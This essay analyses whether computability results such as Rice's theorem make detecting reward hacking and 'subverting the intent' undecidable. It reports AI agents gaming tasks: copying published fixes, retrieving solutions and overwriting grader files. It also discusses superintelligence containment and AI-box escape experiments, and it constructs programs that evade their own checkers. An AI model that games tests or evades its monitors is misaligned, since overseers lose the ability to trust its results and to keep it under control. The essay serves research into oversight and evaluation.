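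McCann says that checking a finite record against a rule of this kind is trivially decidable. Ensuring that programs have no other way to act is harder, and McCann proves this for a formal model of the language with a computer proof checker. Programs can still carry out any computation inside the language. Like the filter of Melo and colleagues, the system checks each output as it comes, so no one has to analyse the program in advance.

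In a simulation with 200 refund requests, the agent proposed 847 actions, of which the gate allowed 423, denied 312 and referred 112 to a person. McCann then replayed the records with the refund limit raised from $500 to $1,000, and the gate would have allowed 89 of the actions it had denied. The gate can enforce either limit, but it cannot determine which one the firm should have.

McCann lists whether the policy is correct as "an orthogonal concern" and warns that a program can carry out a harmful plan if each step is authorized. For example, two refunds of $450 for the same order would both pass a limit of $500 per refund. If the firm meant $500 per order, someone has to write that into the policy, and the gate has to keep a running total for each order.

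### What the summaries leave out

Each of these results has the form "given a definite standard, no algorithm can check every program against it". Summaries tend to omit the definite standard, the word "every", or both. The Max Planck Society's *We wouldn’t be able to control superintelligent machines*, a press release about the 2021 article, says the researchers had shown it to be "fundamentally impossible to control a super-intelligent AI". It later reports correctly that no single algorithm can determine whether an AI would cause harm, but it never mentions the assumption that the control strategies are already written down. CSER wrote its reply partly because many popular accounts had presented the article as showing that complex AI systems cannot avoid unintended consequences.

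Researchers, as well as journalists and press officers, are responsible for the broad wording. "Superintelligence cannot be contained" is the researchers' own title. Melo and colleagues put "the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment" in the titles of both versions of their paper, although the first sentence of each abstract limits the claim to inner alignment.

The 2021 article by Alfonseca and colleagues ends with a story about a different problem. It quotes the mathematician Norbert Wiener's retelling of *The Monkey's Paw*, in which a man wishes for 200 pounds and receives it as compensation after machinery kills his son at work. Wiener warns that learning machines carry out requests just as literally, and that people who ask them for victory had better know what they mean by it. The wish came true exactly as worded, and no harm checker failed. The man had left out a condition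 he would never have thought to state, and the article's best-case assumption excludes such omissions.

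## Why "subverts the intent" does not meet the theorem's conditions as it stands

Some researchers apply Rice's theorem to intent itself, without first replacing intent with a definite property. For example, *The Verification Horizon* (2026), by Qwen, Alibaba's language model team, argues that a perfect verifier for coding agents is not a realistic goal because tests and scoring rules only approximate what people want. It cites Rice's theorem in a footnote as independent support.

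The team also describes intent as "underspecified by nature", whereas the theorem is about sets of programs. To apply it directly to "subverts the intent", one would need all of the following:

- The words pick out a fixed set of programs.
- Whether a program belongs to the set depends on the program alone.
- Programs that compute the same function are either all in the set or all outside it.
- Every program is definitely in or definitely out.

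The phrase fails on all four counts, though some of the failures are much easier to repair than others.

### Intents that nobody has fully stated

"Returns 9 on input 3" defines a fixed set of programs. Its wording determines whether each possible program is in the set, including programs that nobody has written yet. An intent would also define a fixed set if it determined, for every program, whether that program subverts it.

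Written requirements don't determine all those verdicts. Krentsel and colleagues list four ways requirements come to differ from the intent. A requirement may be incomplete. For example, "Put and get values" leaves out that the values should survive a crash. The wording may be ambiguous, such as "Prioritize VIP traffic", which may mean one thing to a company's networking team and another to its billing team. Two requirements may conflict without anyone having decided which matters more, for example if encrypting every request makes it impossible to respond within the time limit. A requirement may also become outdated when the product or the law changes.

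The Qwen Team ran into such omissions when it turned real changes to open-source projects into training tasks. The maintainers' intent often depended on old conventions or on conversations held elsewhere. Some instructions were only a few words long, some referred to private Slack discussions, and some tests required the agent's program to reproduce a typo. The team built an AI judge to filter out bad tasks and compared its verdicts with human labels. On a scale that combines false alarms and misses, where 100 is perfect, the judge scored about 95 at telling whether an instruction was clear, but only 81 at telling whether the tests matched the instruction, even when it was given the correct fix.

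The difficulty is much older than coding agents, and Krentsel and colleagues connect it with two earlier ideas. The computer scientist John McCarthy's qualification problem is that nobody can list every condition on which an intended result depends. A boat will carry someone across a river unless it leaks, or the oars are missing, or someone has chained it to the bank, and so on. Economists who study incomplete contracts make a similar point. A supplier and a customer may agree on a price and a delivery date, then discover that their contract doesn't cover what happens if the port closes.

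All this shows that people write down their intents incompletely, but an unwritten intent can still be definite, like a password that exists only in someone's memory. If all intents were definite, each would determine a set of programs, and Rice's theorem could apply to that set even though nobody had described it. Some tacit requirements may well be definite. For example, the people who ordered the key-value store presumably wanted it to keep their data all along.

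Other intents don't exist until a case comes up. Suppose a firm's refund agent has paid out $20, $45 and $80 with everyone's approval, and the managers then insist on human approval for a refund of $2,000. These four verdicts fit a threshold of $100 and a threshold of $1,000 equally well. The two rules disagree about a refund of $500, and the managers may have no view about that until a customer asks for one. Similarly, as Krentsel and colleagues point out, a model trained to predict the designers' judgements could match every judgement on record and still differ from the designers on a new case.

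If the intent is whatever the managers would say when asked, it defines a set of programs only if they would always give the same answer about the same program. But their answer may depend on who asks, how the question is worded and which other cases they have just seen.

It is also unclear what should count as the intent. Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable Nor Sufficient*, observes that the word can refer to an explicit instruction, a broader goal, an expected consequence or an outcome that the user would have endorsed. These can differ even in ordinary tasks. Suppose a user asks an agent for the cheapest flight to Lisbon, and the agent books one that has a nineteen-hour stopover and arrives after the user's meeting. The booking follows the instruction but defeats the broader goal, and the user didn't expect it. Whether the user would have endorsed it in other circumstances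 may depend on how much money it saved.

Großmann warns that because nobody can observe intentions directly, people can reconstruct them after a bad outcome and call almost anything unintended. Suppose an AI system had invented the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, in the year 2000. By the standards of the time, it would have done what its developers wanted. If Transformers later caused severe harm, someone judging by results could say the system had been misaligned from the start. Großmann proposes fixing the intention in advance, much as courts in negligence cases judge an action by what people could have known at the time.

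Fixing the intention in advance solves the problems of hindsight and changes of mind. "Subverts what this team wanted at noon on Monday" keeps its meaning even if the team wants something else on Tuesday. However, fixing the intention doesn't settle the cases that the team had not yet decided by then.

### The same program in an exam and in a search

Consider a program that takes a question, searches the web for a published answer and returns it. This is cheating in a closed-book exam, but it is what the user wanted if the task is to find published answers. The program's text is the same in both cases, and it returns the same answers given the same questions and web pages.

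"Subverts the intent" is therefore a relation between a program and a task, so it defines a set of programs only once a task is specified. Similarly, "taller than" defines a set of people only once we specify whom they are taller than.

Including the instruction in the program's input does not solve this. An examiner who allows books and one who forbids them may both write "Answer the following questions". The program receives the same words from both and does the same thing, but if it consults a book, it subverts only the second examiner's intent.

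The Qwen Team had to draw this kind of distinction in training. It turned off network access for tasks that could be solved without it, so a web request that was normal in one task was not allowed in another. It also counted looking up someone else's fix as a shortcut, because the agents were supposed to find the bug themselves, although a programmer at work who applied a published fix would usually have done a good job. An automated review found such lookups in about 7 per cent of runs. In about 4 per cent of runs, agents retrieved the solution to the task itself, and 72 per cent of those runs passed the tests, compared with 60 per cent of all runs. The retrieval may not explain the whole difference, because solutions may be easier to find for some kinds of task.

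In such cases the final product may be identical to an honest one. Suppose one agent tracks down a bug and changes a single "<" to "<=", while another copies the same change from a published fix. The two patches match character for character, so an evaluator could not work out from their text or behaviour which agent copied, and would have to look at what the agents did.

Facts outside the task can also matter. Großmann describes an AI system that helps a drug company optimize how a protein binds to its target. This looks harmless, but a new pathogen may later turn out to rely on a closely related interaction. The company might then not want the same help, even though the program and the instruction would be the same.

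Holding everything except the program fixed can remove this obstacle. For one exam, with one set of rules, on one date and in one environment, "breaks the rules of this exam" can be a property of programs. Each task then has its own set of programs that break its rules, and Rice's theorem can apply to any of these sets that meets the other conditions.

### Right answers by different methods

Suppose a teacher asks for a program that counts the prime numbers below 1,000. One pupil submits a program that tests each number in turn and prints 168. Another looks up the answer and submits a program that just prints 168. If the purpose of the exercise was to learn how to test for primes, only the second program subverts the intent. The property is then not semantic, because it holds for only one of two programs that compute the same function. If the teacher had only needed the number, both programs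 would have been fine.

The proof of Rice's theorem from the recursion theorem shows why this matters. It constructs a program *e* that runs the checker on its own text and then does whatever makes the verdict wrong. This construction fails for the property "has the number 168 in its text". The program that prints 168 has this property, and the one that tests each number lacks it, but *e* has to contain the text of both, so it contains 168 whatever it does later. If the checker's verdict on *e* is "yes", *e* goes on to test each number, but the verdict is still right. The proof requires the verdict to be wrong because *e* computes the same function as a program without the property, but that inference is valid only for semantic properties.

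Counting the agent's whole record of actions as its output would make more properties semantic, but it would also change which function the theorem is about.

### Fox's theory of traits

*On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines* (Fox, 2024) develops a general theory of properties that depend on how a program works. Fox defines a trait as any set of Turing machines, and the class of a machine as the set of all machines that compute the same function. A trait is semantic, in the usual sense, if it contains the whole class of each of its members. Fox calls every other trait syntactic, using the word broadly to include traits that concern running time or memory as well as those that concern a program's text.

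Fox then restates Rice's theorem for traits. The proof replaces a trait with the set of functions computed by the machines that have it, and applies the original theorem to that set.

A trait can also be semantic except for a few machines. Fox divides each trait into a semantic part, the machines whose whole class belongs to the trait, and a syntactic part, the rest. For example, the trait "computes the square, or is this one particular program that prints 7" has all the squaring programs in its semantic part and a single program in its syntactic part. Fox proves that a trait with a non-empty semantic part and a finite, non-empty syntactic part is undecidable. Given a checker for such a trait, correcting its answers for the finitely many programs in the syntactic part would turn it into a checker for the semantic part, which Rice's theorem rules out.

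Any non-trivial trait that limits running time is syntactic, like the speed requirement on the key-value store.

Fox uses this theory to criticize Alfonseca and colleagues' argument about superintelligence. They treated containment as a property of a machine's output, which makes it semantic. Fox thinks a contained machine must also avoid leaking dangerous information while it works. Suppose a machine writes a dangerous secret on its tape, erases it, and then does exactly what a harmless machine would do. The two machines have the same output, but anyone watching the first machine's tape could have read the secret. If containment covers such leaks, it is syntactic, and Rice's theorem does not show that it is undecidable.

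Fox makes a similar point about intelligence. If ChatGPT had taken a year to answer each question, people would probably have thought it less intelligent, however good the answers were. Fox conjectures that intelligence requires some limit on running time, which would make intelligence a syntactic property too. Fox thinks the argument by Alfonseca and colleagues depends on these traits being semantic, which they had not shown.

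Fox still accepts that Rice's theorem makes containment undecidable if containment concerns only outputs. The `HaltHarm` reduction doesn't use Rice's theorem, so the missing premise doesn't affect it, as long as running *T* in isolation counts as harmless. That is no longer obvious under Fox's stricter definition, because *T* might write a secret to its memory.

Fox also suspects that containment is undecidable after all, because a contained machine might persuade someone to release it. The evidence includes five informal role-playing experiments in which the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky played the machine and talked his way out three times. This evidence suggests that containment is hard to maintain, but it has little bearing on whether an algorithm could tell contained machines from others.

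### A table of sines

Fox defines a trait as a set of machines, so every machine either has a given trait or lacks it. Fox recognizes that ordinary words don't have such sharp boundaries, and treats stating human wishes precisely enough for machines as a separate problem. Fox quotes Bertrand Russell's remark that everything is vague "to a degree you do not realize" until you try to be exact. Fox also quotes the philosopher Derek Leben on the word "harm". Leben asks whether it harms people to insult them, lie to them or trespass on their property, and how likely harm must be before an action that might cause it counts as harmful.

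"Subverts the intent" has borderline cases too. Suppose a team asks an agent for a fast sine function, and the grader checks the result at every whole degree to ten decimal places. The agent's program stores the sine of each whole degree in a table and interpolates linearly between them. It passes every test, but between whole degrees it can be wrong by up to about 0.00004.

One designer objects that the program has memorized the answers to the tests. Another replies that programmers have long used tables like this to speed up such functions, and that an error of 0.00004 is too small to notice in computer graphics. The designers agree about everything the program does. They both attended the meeting where the team wrote the instruction, and nobody there mentioned accuracy between whole degrees.

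This case falls between two clear ones. A program that computed every sine to ten decimal places from a formula would clearly be acceptable, while one that returned 0 for every angle that wasn't a whole number of degrees would clearly be an exploit. One could write a long series of programs from the first to the second, each slightly less accurate than the last, and no particular error would mark the point where a good approximation becomes an exploit.

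The team could settle the dispute by requiring six correct decimal places at every angle, in which case the table would fail, or by deciding that four are enough. Either would be a new decision, because both fit everything the team had wanted before.

Disagreements of this kind also arise in published research. Großmann discusses a well-known attempt to remove gender bias from the word associations that language software learns. The researchers removed the association between "receptionist" and "female" but kept the one between "queen" and "female", so they had to judge which associations were stereotypes and which were part of a word's meaning. Reasonable people could disagree about how to classify the association between "midwife" and "female".

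Some philosophers think that even vague words have exact boundaries that nobody can discover. If so, the sine program either subverts the intent or doesn't, but the designers can't find out which. This view is hard to refute, but if we relied on it to apply Rice's theorem, the conclusion would depend on a disputed theory of language as well as on computability theory.

The proofs of Rice's theorem show that a checker must give some program the wrong verdict, which makes sense only if that program has a correct verdict. The sine program is a borderline case and has no correct verdict, unless those philosophers are right. But a proof can still work despite borderline cases if it needs only programs whose verdicts everyone agrees on, as the `HaltHarm` reduction did.

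### Properties outside the theorem can still be undecidable

None of this makes exploits easy to detect. If an intent doesn't determine a set of programs, the question of whether a program subverts it is neither decidable nor undecidable, because there are no correct answers to compute. If the intent determines a set that isn't semantic, the question may be decidable or undecidable.

In one sense, most properties of programs are undecidable. Moyen and Simonsen (2017), in *Computability in the Lattice of Equivalence Relations*, point out that this follows from counting alone. Each algorithm is a finite text, so one could list all algorithms, but no list could include every set of programs. There are therefore far more sets of programs than algorithms to decide them. But this doesn't tell us much about any particular property, because the properties people can describe in words also fit on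 a list.

Fox's proof that some syntactic traits are undecidable uses machines that have *n* states and stop on every input. The proof has a gap because it first assumes a separate checker for each *n*, but then uses a single checker for all of them. Fox also confuses stopping on every input with stopping on one given input. The conclusion is still correct, because the earlier example, "contains a multiplication sign and stops on every input", is neither semantic nor decidable.

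The same is true of a property much closer to cheating. Suppose an exam's rules forbid programs from opening the file `answers.txt`. A program can open the file without changing what it returns, so "opens the file at some point" is not semantic if behaviour means the returned value. But if `HaltHarm` opened `answers.txt` instead of running `HarmHumans()`, the same reduction would show that no algorithm can determine, for every program, whether it will break the rule.

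Other results extend Rice's theorem to intensional properties, which depend on how a program computes. Andrea Asperti proved one of the first in 2008. His theorem covers every non-trivial property that two programs must either both have or both lack if they compute the same function and their running times grow at the same rate.

Baldan, Ranzato and Zhang (2022), in *Intensional Kleene and Rice theorems for abstract program semantics*, illustrate this with sorting. For a list of length *n*, merge sort takes time proportional to *n* log *n*, and insertion sort takes time proportional to *n*². Both sort lists correctly, so "sorts in time proportional to *n* log *n*" is not semantic. It is undecidable all the same, and one can see why by adapting the recursion proof:

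1. Let *e* be a program that first runs the checker on its own text.
2. If the verdict is "yes", *e* sorts its input with insertion sort. If it is "no", *e* uses merge sort.
3. Running the checker takes the same time however long the list is, so it doesn't affect how the running time of *e* grows. That depends only on the sorting method.
4. The verdict is therefore wrong in both cases.

This assumes that *e* can run either method without slowing it down by more than a constant factor, which is possible in some models of computation and perhaps not in others.

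The same construction fails for Hemaspaandra and Rothe's example property, "runs for at least seven steps on input 1776". Running the checker would normally take more than seven steps, so *e* would have the property whatever it did next, and a "yes" from the checker would be correct.

Asperti's theorem also limits the usefulness of Fox's observation that speed requirements are syntactic. The theorem may apply if "fast" refers to how running time grows, but not if it means an exact limit on the number of steps for each input length. Adding enough steps to a program that meets such a limit will break the limit without changing how the running time grows, so the original program has the property and the slower version doesn't.

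Moyen and Simonsen later weakened the requirements further. As Baldan and colleagues state it, the result needs only two functions, one whose programs all have the property and one whose programs all lack it. The property is then undecidable, however it divides the programs for every other function. The recursion proof works as before if the "yes" program computes the first function and the "no" program computes the second. The researchers extend this to other ways of grouping programs, but their conditions exclude some, such as grouping by exactly how many different variables a program uses on each input.

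This matters for exploits that concern a program's method. Suppose a programming course asks students to write their own sorting program, and the grader tests it on 100 lists. A program cheats if it passes those tests but either sorts some other list wrongly or calls a library's sorting function. This property is not semantic, because two correct sorting programs can differ in whether they call the library. But every program that sorts the 100 test lists and returns all other lists unchanged cheats, and no program that runs forever on every list does, because it fails the tests. By Moyen and Simonsen's result, no algorithm can correctly decide for every program whether it cheats. The property would still be undecidable if the course allowed library calls, because the proof doesn't depend on the rule against them.

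## The objection that every precise version would be undecidable

Suppose the designers who disagreed about the table of sines agree to accept no error larger than 0.000001. A program then subverts their intent if it passes the tests but is wrong by more than that at some angle. This property is semantic and non-trivial, so by Rice's theorem no algorithm can decide it for every program. The same is true for any other limit they choose.

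An opponent of the logical claim can argue that vagueness makes no difference. A precise version of a vague expression is an exact definition that agrees with it on all its clear cases. The designers haven't said which precise version of "subverts the intent" they mean, but if every version is undecidable, the choice hardly matters.

### Truth on every precise version

The opponent needs a theory of how vague sentences can be true in order to get from "every precise version is undecidable" to "subverting the intent is undecidable". Supervaluationism is one such theory, and *Vagueness, Truth and Logic* (Fine, 1975) is its best-known defence. Under supervaluationism, a vague sentence is true if it is true on every way of making it completely precise, false if it is false on every way, and otherwise neither.

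Fine illustrates vagueness with an invented word, "nice", which has only two rules. A whole number is nice if it is greater than 15 and not nice if it is less than 13. "20 is nice" is true on every precise version of the word. "14 is nice" is true on some and false on others, so it is neither true nor false.

Precise versions also have to respect logical links between borderline cases, which Fine calls penumbral connections. Suppose a blob of colour is on the border between pink and red. "The blob is pink" and "The blob is red" are each neither true nor false, but "The blob is pink and red" is false, because no precise version puts the blob in both categories. Similarly, the designers may or may not accept an error of 0.00004, but no sensible precise version would reject a program for that error and accept a less accurate but otherwise identical one.

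On this theory, a claim that something exists can be true even though no particular example makes it true. Fine's example is the claim that there is an exact number of hairs at which one more would stop a man being bald. This is true on every precise version of "bald", because each version has a cutoff. The cutoff differs between versions, so no particular number is definitely the right one.

So for any given checker, the opponent can conclude from Rice's theorem only that the checker is wrong about some program on every precise version, and it might be a different program for each version. The designers could reply that they don't mind a checker that is wrong only about tables of sines and other borderline cases.

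The premise that every precise version is semantic is also doubtful. The designers might accept an error of 0.00004 from a program that calculates its answers but not from one that looks them up in a table. Two programs that return the same values can then get different verdicts, so Rice's theorem doesn't apply to this rule. In Fine's terms, the opponent assumes that "programs that behave alike get the same verdict" is a penumbral connection, which is false for some tasks.

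Supervaluationism is itself disputed, and Fine has since proposed a different theory.

### Clear cases are enough

A short proof avoids these difficulties by using only the clear cases. Let *A* be the set of programs that clearly subvert the intent, and *B* the set of programs that clearly do not. Borderline programs are in neither set. The proof makes three assumptions:

- Each set has at least one member.
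- No program is in both sets.
- Each set is closed under equal behaviour, meaning that if a program is in the set, so is every other program that computes the same function.

So no algorithm that always stops can answer "yes" for every program in *A* and "no" for every program in *B*, whatever it answers for other programs.

To prove this, suppose that there is such an algorithm, and let *C* be the set of programs for which it answers "yes". Then *C* contains all of *A* and none of *B*. Choose a program *a* from *A* and a program *b* from *B*. By the recursion theorem, which allows a program to use its own text, there is a program *e* that works like this:

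```
e(x):
    if e is in C:
        run b on x
    else:
        run a on x
```

There are two possibilities:

1. If *e* is in *C*, it computes the same function as *b*, so it is in *B*. But *C* contains no members of *B*, so *e* is not in *C*.
2. If *e* is not in *C*, it computes the same function as *a*, so it is in *A*. But *C* contains every member of *A*, so *e* is in *C*.

Both lead to a contradiction, so there is no such algorithm. Logicians call two sets like these recursively inseparable. *Recursive inseparability of classical theories of a binary predicate and non-classical logics* (2025) defines two sets with no common members as separable if some decidable set contains all of one and none of the other.

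For the sine function, let *a* return the right answer at whole degrees and 0 everywhere else, and let *b* compute every sine to ten decimal places from a formula. If a checker's verdict on *e* is "exploit", *e* runs *b* and computes every sine correctly. Otherwise, *e* runs *a* and returns 0 between whole degrees. The two designers disagree about the table, but they would agree about *e* in either case, so the checker can be wrong even if nobody has completed the definition of their intent.

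The proof doesn't need a complete list of clear cases, so it works even if "clear case" is itself vague. Fine calls this higher-order vagueness. If Herbert is borderline bald and James has slightly less hair, it may be unclear whether James is a borderline case or a clear one. For the proof, *A* can consist of just the programs that compute the same function as *a*, and *B* of just those that compute the same function as *b*. Moyen and Simonsen's result also needs only two functions, but it concerns a property that every program either has or lacks, whereas here the remaining programs may have no correct verdict.

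The proof also shows that the opponent's original claim about precise versions is correct after all. A precise version has to agree with all the clear cases, so the set of programs it defines contains all of *A* and none of *B*, and no algorithm decides such a set. This holds even if the precise version isn't semantic, as with the rule that allows errors in calculated answers but not in answers from a table. Such a rule can divide the borderline programs by their method, as long as it still includes all of *A* and none of *B*.

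### Referring doubtful cases to a person

Adding a third verdict, "unsure", for cases that a person should look at does not avoid the problem. Suppose a checker always stopped, judged all the clear cases correctly and referred only borderline ones. The set of programs that it called exploits would contain all of *A* and none of *B*, and the checker would decide that set, which the same proof shows is impossible. So a checker that always stops must either misjudge some clear cases or refer some of them to a person.

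There are also infinitely many of these failures. If there were only finitely many, someone could store the right answers for those programs in a table, and the corrected checker would handle every clear case.

The result depends on the checker always giving an answer. Let one set contain the programs that return 7 on input 0, and the other those that return 8. The proof above shows that the two sets are inseparable. We can still get the right answer for every member of either set by running the program on input 0. But some programs in neither set never stop on input 0, so this method never gives an answer for them.

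For the sine function, longer testing can settle only one kind of clear case. A tester can try more and more angles between whole degrees and report an exploit if one gives an error too large for anyone to accept. This will eventually expose every program that behaves like *a*. If the program behaves like *b*, the tester will never find such an error, and so can never accept the program on this evidence alone. A deadline would force an answer, but the tester would then be wrong about some clear case.

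### The Scott–Curry theorem

Logicians have known a closely related result since the 1960s. It concerns the lambda calculus, a notation for functions in which computing means replacing a function's variable with its argument. For example, (λ*x*. *x* × *x*) 3 becomes 3 × 3. Two expressions, or terms, are convertible if a series of such steps, forwards or backwards, turns one into the other.

The Scott–Curry theorem is that no algorithm can separate two non-empty sets of terms if each set contains every term convertible to any of its members. Dana Scott proved it in 1963, and Haskell Curry independently found a slightly less general version, published in 1969. The proof uses a term that applies the supposed algorithm to its own code number and then does the opposite, as *e* does.

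It follows that no algorithm can tell, for every pair of terms, whether they are convertible. If there were one, we could choose any term and separate the terms convertible to it from all the others.

Convertible terms compute the same function, but two terms can do so without being convertible. A term that squares by multiplying and one that squares by adding odd numbers can return the same result for every whole number even though no series of conversion steps leads from one to the other. By the theorem, no algorithm can then separate the terms convertible to the first from those convertible to the second, even though all of them compute squares.

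So sets can be inseparable even if their programs differ only in how they reach the same results. But the theorem doesn't cover every difference in method. Convertibility doesn't depend on the number of steps, so a term can run the algorithm on itself and still be convertible to the term it then imitates.

### When equal behaviour does not settle the verdict

The opponent still has to show that the clear cases of subversion are closed under equal behaviour, and sometimes they aren't. In the exercise about prime numbers, some programs that print 168 are honest and some are not. Any program that prints something else fails the test, so it isn't an exploit. So no behaviour guarantees that the program producing it is a clear exploit, and the proof has no suitable program *a*.

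The same problem arises with two identical patches, one copied and one worked out honestly, if the patch is all that counts as behaviour.

Researchers can avoid much of this by judging the agent instead of the patch, and counting everything the agent does as its output. Majumdar (2026) gives a suitable definition in *The Relativity of AGI*, although for a different purpose. Majumdar argues that "artificial general intelligence" has no definite meaning until someone specifies the tasks, how often each occurs, how to measure success and what resources the agent may use.

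In Majumdar's framework, an interaction history is the alternating sequence of an agent's observations and actions, starting with an observation. A task consists of an environment and a function that scores the complete history. Agents may act randomly, so the definition of a semantic property uses the probabilities of histories. For a fixed set of tasks and fixed resource limits, a property is semantic if any two agents that produce every history with the same probability on each task either both have the property or both lack it.

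By this standard, the two agents with identical patches behave differently. One agent's history shows it opening a web page and copying the fix, while the other's shows it running the program and tracing the error. If the task forbids looking up published fixes, an agent that always looks them up is clearly an exploit, whatever its code looks like. Specifying the task and its rules also resolves the case of the program that cheats in one exam and is allowed in another.

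The inseparability proof then works for agents. Let *a* be an agent that copies the published fix and *b* one that finds the bug. Agent *e* runs the checker on its own text before taking any action in the environment. If the checker returns "exploit", *e* acts as *b* would, and otherwise it acts as *a* would. Its history exactly matches that of the agent it imitates, so the checker is wrong about *e*.

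This requires that the private calculation leave no trace in the history. If the record includes the time of each action, *e* will start later than *a* or *b*. If it includes the agent's working memory, the calculation will be visible. Usually, neither would change the verdict, since an agent that copies a forbidden fix an hour late has still copied it. But the histories would differ, so the proof needs the extra premise that such differences don't affect the verdict.

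An agent that has to run its own checker also needs enough time and memory to do so, and it might exceed its limits. Majumdar overlooks this when applying Rice's theorem, which is about programs with no limit on running time, to agents with limited resources. If the list of tasks is short and each run has a limited number of steps, one could in principle find the answer by simulating every possible run. The definition of a semantic property is still useful without the theorem.

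A time limit in the grader causes a similar problem. Suppose the sine tests allow one second per answer. If *e* runs the checker for an hour before answering, it fails the tests, so it isn't an exploit even if it then behaves like *a*. But *e* can store the right answers for whole degrees, return them at once, and run the checker only when it receives another angle. It then passes all the tests, and the proof works as before. If the intent also requires a fast answer at every angle, this construction no longer works, because the long delay at other angles would be a reason to call *e* an exploit.

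Some differences between agents don't appear in any interaction history. One agent might remember from its training that there are 168 primes below 1,000, while another works it out silently, and both might then print the number and do nothing else. If the examiner cares which of them did the calculation, the verdict depends on more than their histories.

But a few such cases do not defeat the proof, which needs only one behavior that is clearly an exploit and one that clearly isn't, regardless of what goes on inside the agent. An agent that does nothing fails the task without exploiting it. Many tasks also have an obvious candidate for an exploit, such as overwriting the grader's file so that it accepts anything. To avoid the result, one would have to argue that even overwriting the grader's file might be acceptable, depending on how the agent came to do it.

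### Judgement after long reflection

The proof doesn't settle the borderline cases. One could try to settle them by defining the intent as whatever a particular person would judge after thinking about each case for long enough. Christiano (2012), in *A formalization of indirect normativity*, proposed a definition of this kind for an AI system's goals. "Indirect normativity" is Bostrom's term for defining an AI's values through some idealized process instead of stating them directly. Christiano offered the definition as a precise specification of a goal, but not as an adequate solution to the problem of controlling AI.

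According to the blog post *Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem*, the proposal starts with a mathematical model of one human brain and an imaginary environment in which that brain spends centuries thinking about what is good. The AI's goal is whatever utility function (a numerical scoring of outcomes) the brain settles on. The post compares this with defining a number as "the number of primes less than 2<sup>2<sup>100</sup></sup>", which is easy to state and very hard to compute.

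We could adapt this to the sine function by simulating one of the designers. The simulated designer reads a program's text, thinks about it for 500 simulated years, and says whether the program subverts the team's intent. If we define subversion by her answer, every program gets a verdict, including the table of sines.

However, a simulation of fixed length is an algorithm that always stops, so the property it defines is decidable, even if no real computer could run the simulation. The inseparability proof shows that the simulated designer must be wrong about some clear cases. For example, *e* could contain the whole simulation, run it on its own text and act against her verdict. If she concluded after 500 years that *e* was an exploit, *e* would compute every sine correctly. Her verdict would contradict the intent in a case the real designers find clear, so her verdicts would not define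 a precise version of that intent.

One remedy is to hide the program's text from her and give her a true answer to every question she asks about the function it computes. She could then be right about *e*. She would also give the same verdict on any two programs that compute the same function, so the property would be semantic. If she accepted some programs and rejected others, Rice's theorem would make the property undecidable. Nobody could run this simulation, because no algorithm can answer all the questions she might ask.

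This gives the opponent a formal property of the kind that Rice's theorem requires. But there are many such properties, and it is unclear whether any of them matches the intent. *Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* asks whose brain to model, at what age, in what environment and for how long. Even small details could matter. For instance, hunger makes people less charitable, so leaving it out of the model might seem an improvement, but having been hungry may also be part of why people care about others' suffering. The post says a person's views might eventually settle, although even this could depend on the other choices.

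The two designers might still disagree about the sine function case after 500 years. We would then have two formal properties and no way to determine from the original intent which was right.

A commenter on Christiano's post *Formalizing value extrapolation* worries that the person in the simulation would need a certain minimum intelligence, and that a village fool would fail. This worry makes sense only if we have some other standard for judging the answers, because if the intent were whatever the simulated person said, nobody chosen for the role could get it wrong.

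*Extrapolating values without outsourcing*, a reply to Christiano on the forum LessWrong, objects that the proposal leaves it to the simulated humans to extrapolate people's values. The same objection applies to the adapted version, which specifies whom to ask about the table of sines but gives the team no accuracy requirement to put in the instruction or the tests.

### A narrower logical claim

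Rice's theorem requires a definite verdict on every program, and "subverts the intent" does not provide one, so the logical claim holds to that extent. But the designers can face undecidability even with a vague property, because the proof from the recursion theorem works without most of those verdicts.

A defensible version of the objection covers only the clear cases. Suppose one kind of behaviour on a task is clearly an exploit and another clearly isn't, regardless of how a program produces them. Then no algorithm that always gives an answer can classify every clear case correctly. Borderline cases may have no right answer, and calling them undecidable confuses the lack of a decision about what counts as an exploit with a limit on algorithms.

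The causal claim is unaffected. The inseparability proof constructs a program that runs its own checker and acts against the verdict, which the key-value store that regenerated its values did not do. The proof's validity does not depend on how many of the recorded exploits came from a missing requirement.

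## What computability still limits once a specification is written

Suppose the designers of a coding task write down an exact rule: the agent never writes to the test directory. Applying it takes no guesswork about anyone's intent, because each action either writes to that directory or doesn't. Whether computability still gets in the way depends on which of four questions the designers ask:

- Did this finished run break the rule?
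- Can this agent break the rule within a fixed number of steps?
- Will this agent ever break the rule?
- Which of all possible agents will ever break the rule?

### Finished runs and bounded runs

A finished run is the easiest case. If the log lists 200 actions, a program can test whether each is a write to the test directory, and it stops after at most 200 tests. *Computability Classes for Enforcement Mechanisms* (Hamlen, Morrisett and Schneider, 2006) discusses a very similar rule, that a program must never write to the boot sector of a disk, which the paper models as memory cells 0 to 511. One can always search a finite record for a write to those cells.

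Whether an agent can break the rule within a fixed number of steps is also decidable. Hamlen and colleagues explain the method with the property "stops within 100 steps". A program can read at most 100 symbols of input in 100 steps, so one can check the property by running the program for 100 steps on every possible string of 100 symbols. The same method would find any write to the test directory within those steps. But if each symbol is a 0 or a 1, there are 2<sup>100</sup> strings, or about 1.3 × 10<sup>30</sup>. A computer that tried a billion strings every second would take about 40 trillion years.

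Each extra bit doubles the number of inputs. At a billion inputs per second, trying every 30-bit input takes about a second, and trying every 64-bit input takes almost 600 years.

Much of an agent's input consists of the results of its own commands. If each command can have ten different results, a run of 200 commands can go in 10<sup>200</sup> ways. Moser and colleagues prove that an agent's exact average score is still computable in such a setting if the possible actions and results are finite in number, the run has a fixed length, and the agent's computing time per step is limited. An algorithm must also give the probability of each result and the final reward as exact fractions. The proof adds up the contributions of all possible runs, which nobody could do in practice for 10<sup>200</sup> of them.

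Checking a program on every possible 100-bit input is infeasible, which is different from being undecidable. A faster computer or a better method can make a finite search practical. For example, if someone notices that the program ignores all but ten of its input bits, 1,024 runs are enough. No such improvement can produce an algorithm that correctly answers every case of an undecidable problem.

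### One agent and all agents

If the task and the environment are fixed, "Will this agent ever write to the test directory?" is a single question, so it cannot be undecidable in the sense that applies to classes of questions. It may still be very hard to answer if the agent can run indefinitely.

If an agent runs on a computer with a fixed amount of memory and no outside input, a long enough run would show whether it ever writes to the test directory. A computer whose complete state fits in *n* bits has at most 2<sup>*n*</sup> states. If it hasn't stopped after that many steps, it has returned to an earlier state and will keep repeating itself, so an agent that hasn't written to the test directory by then never will.

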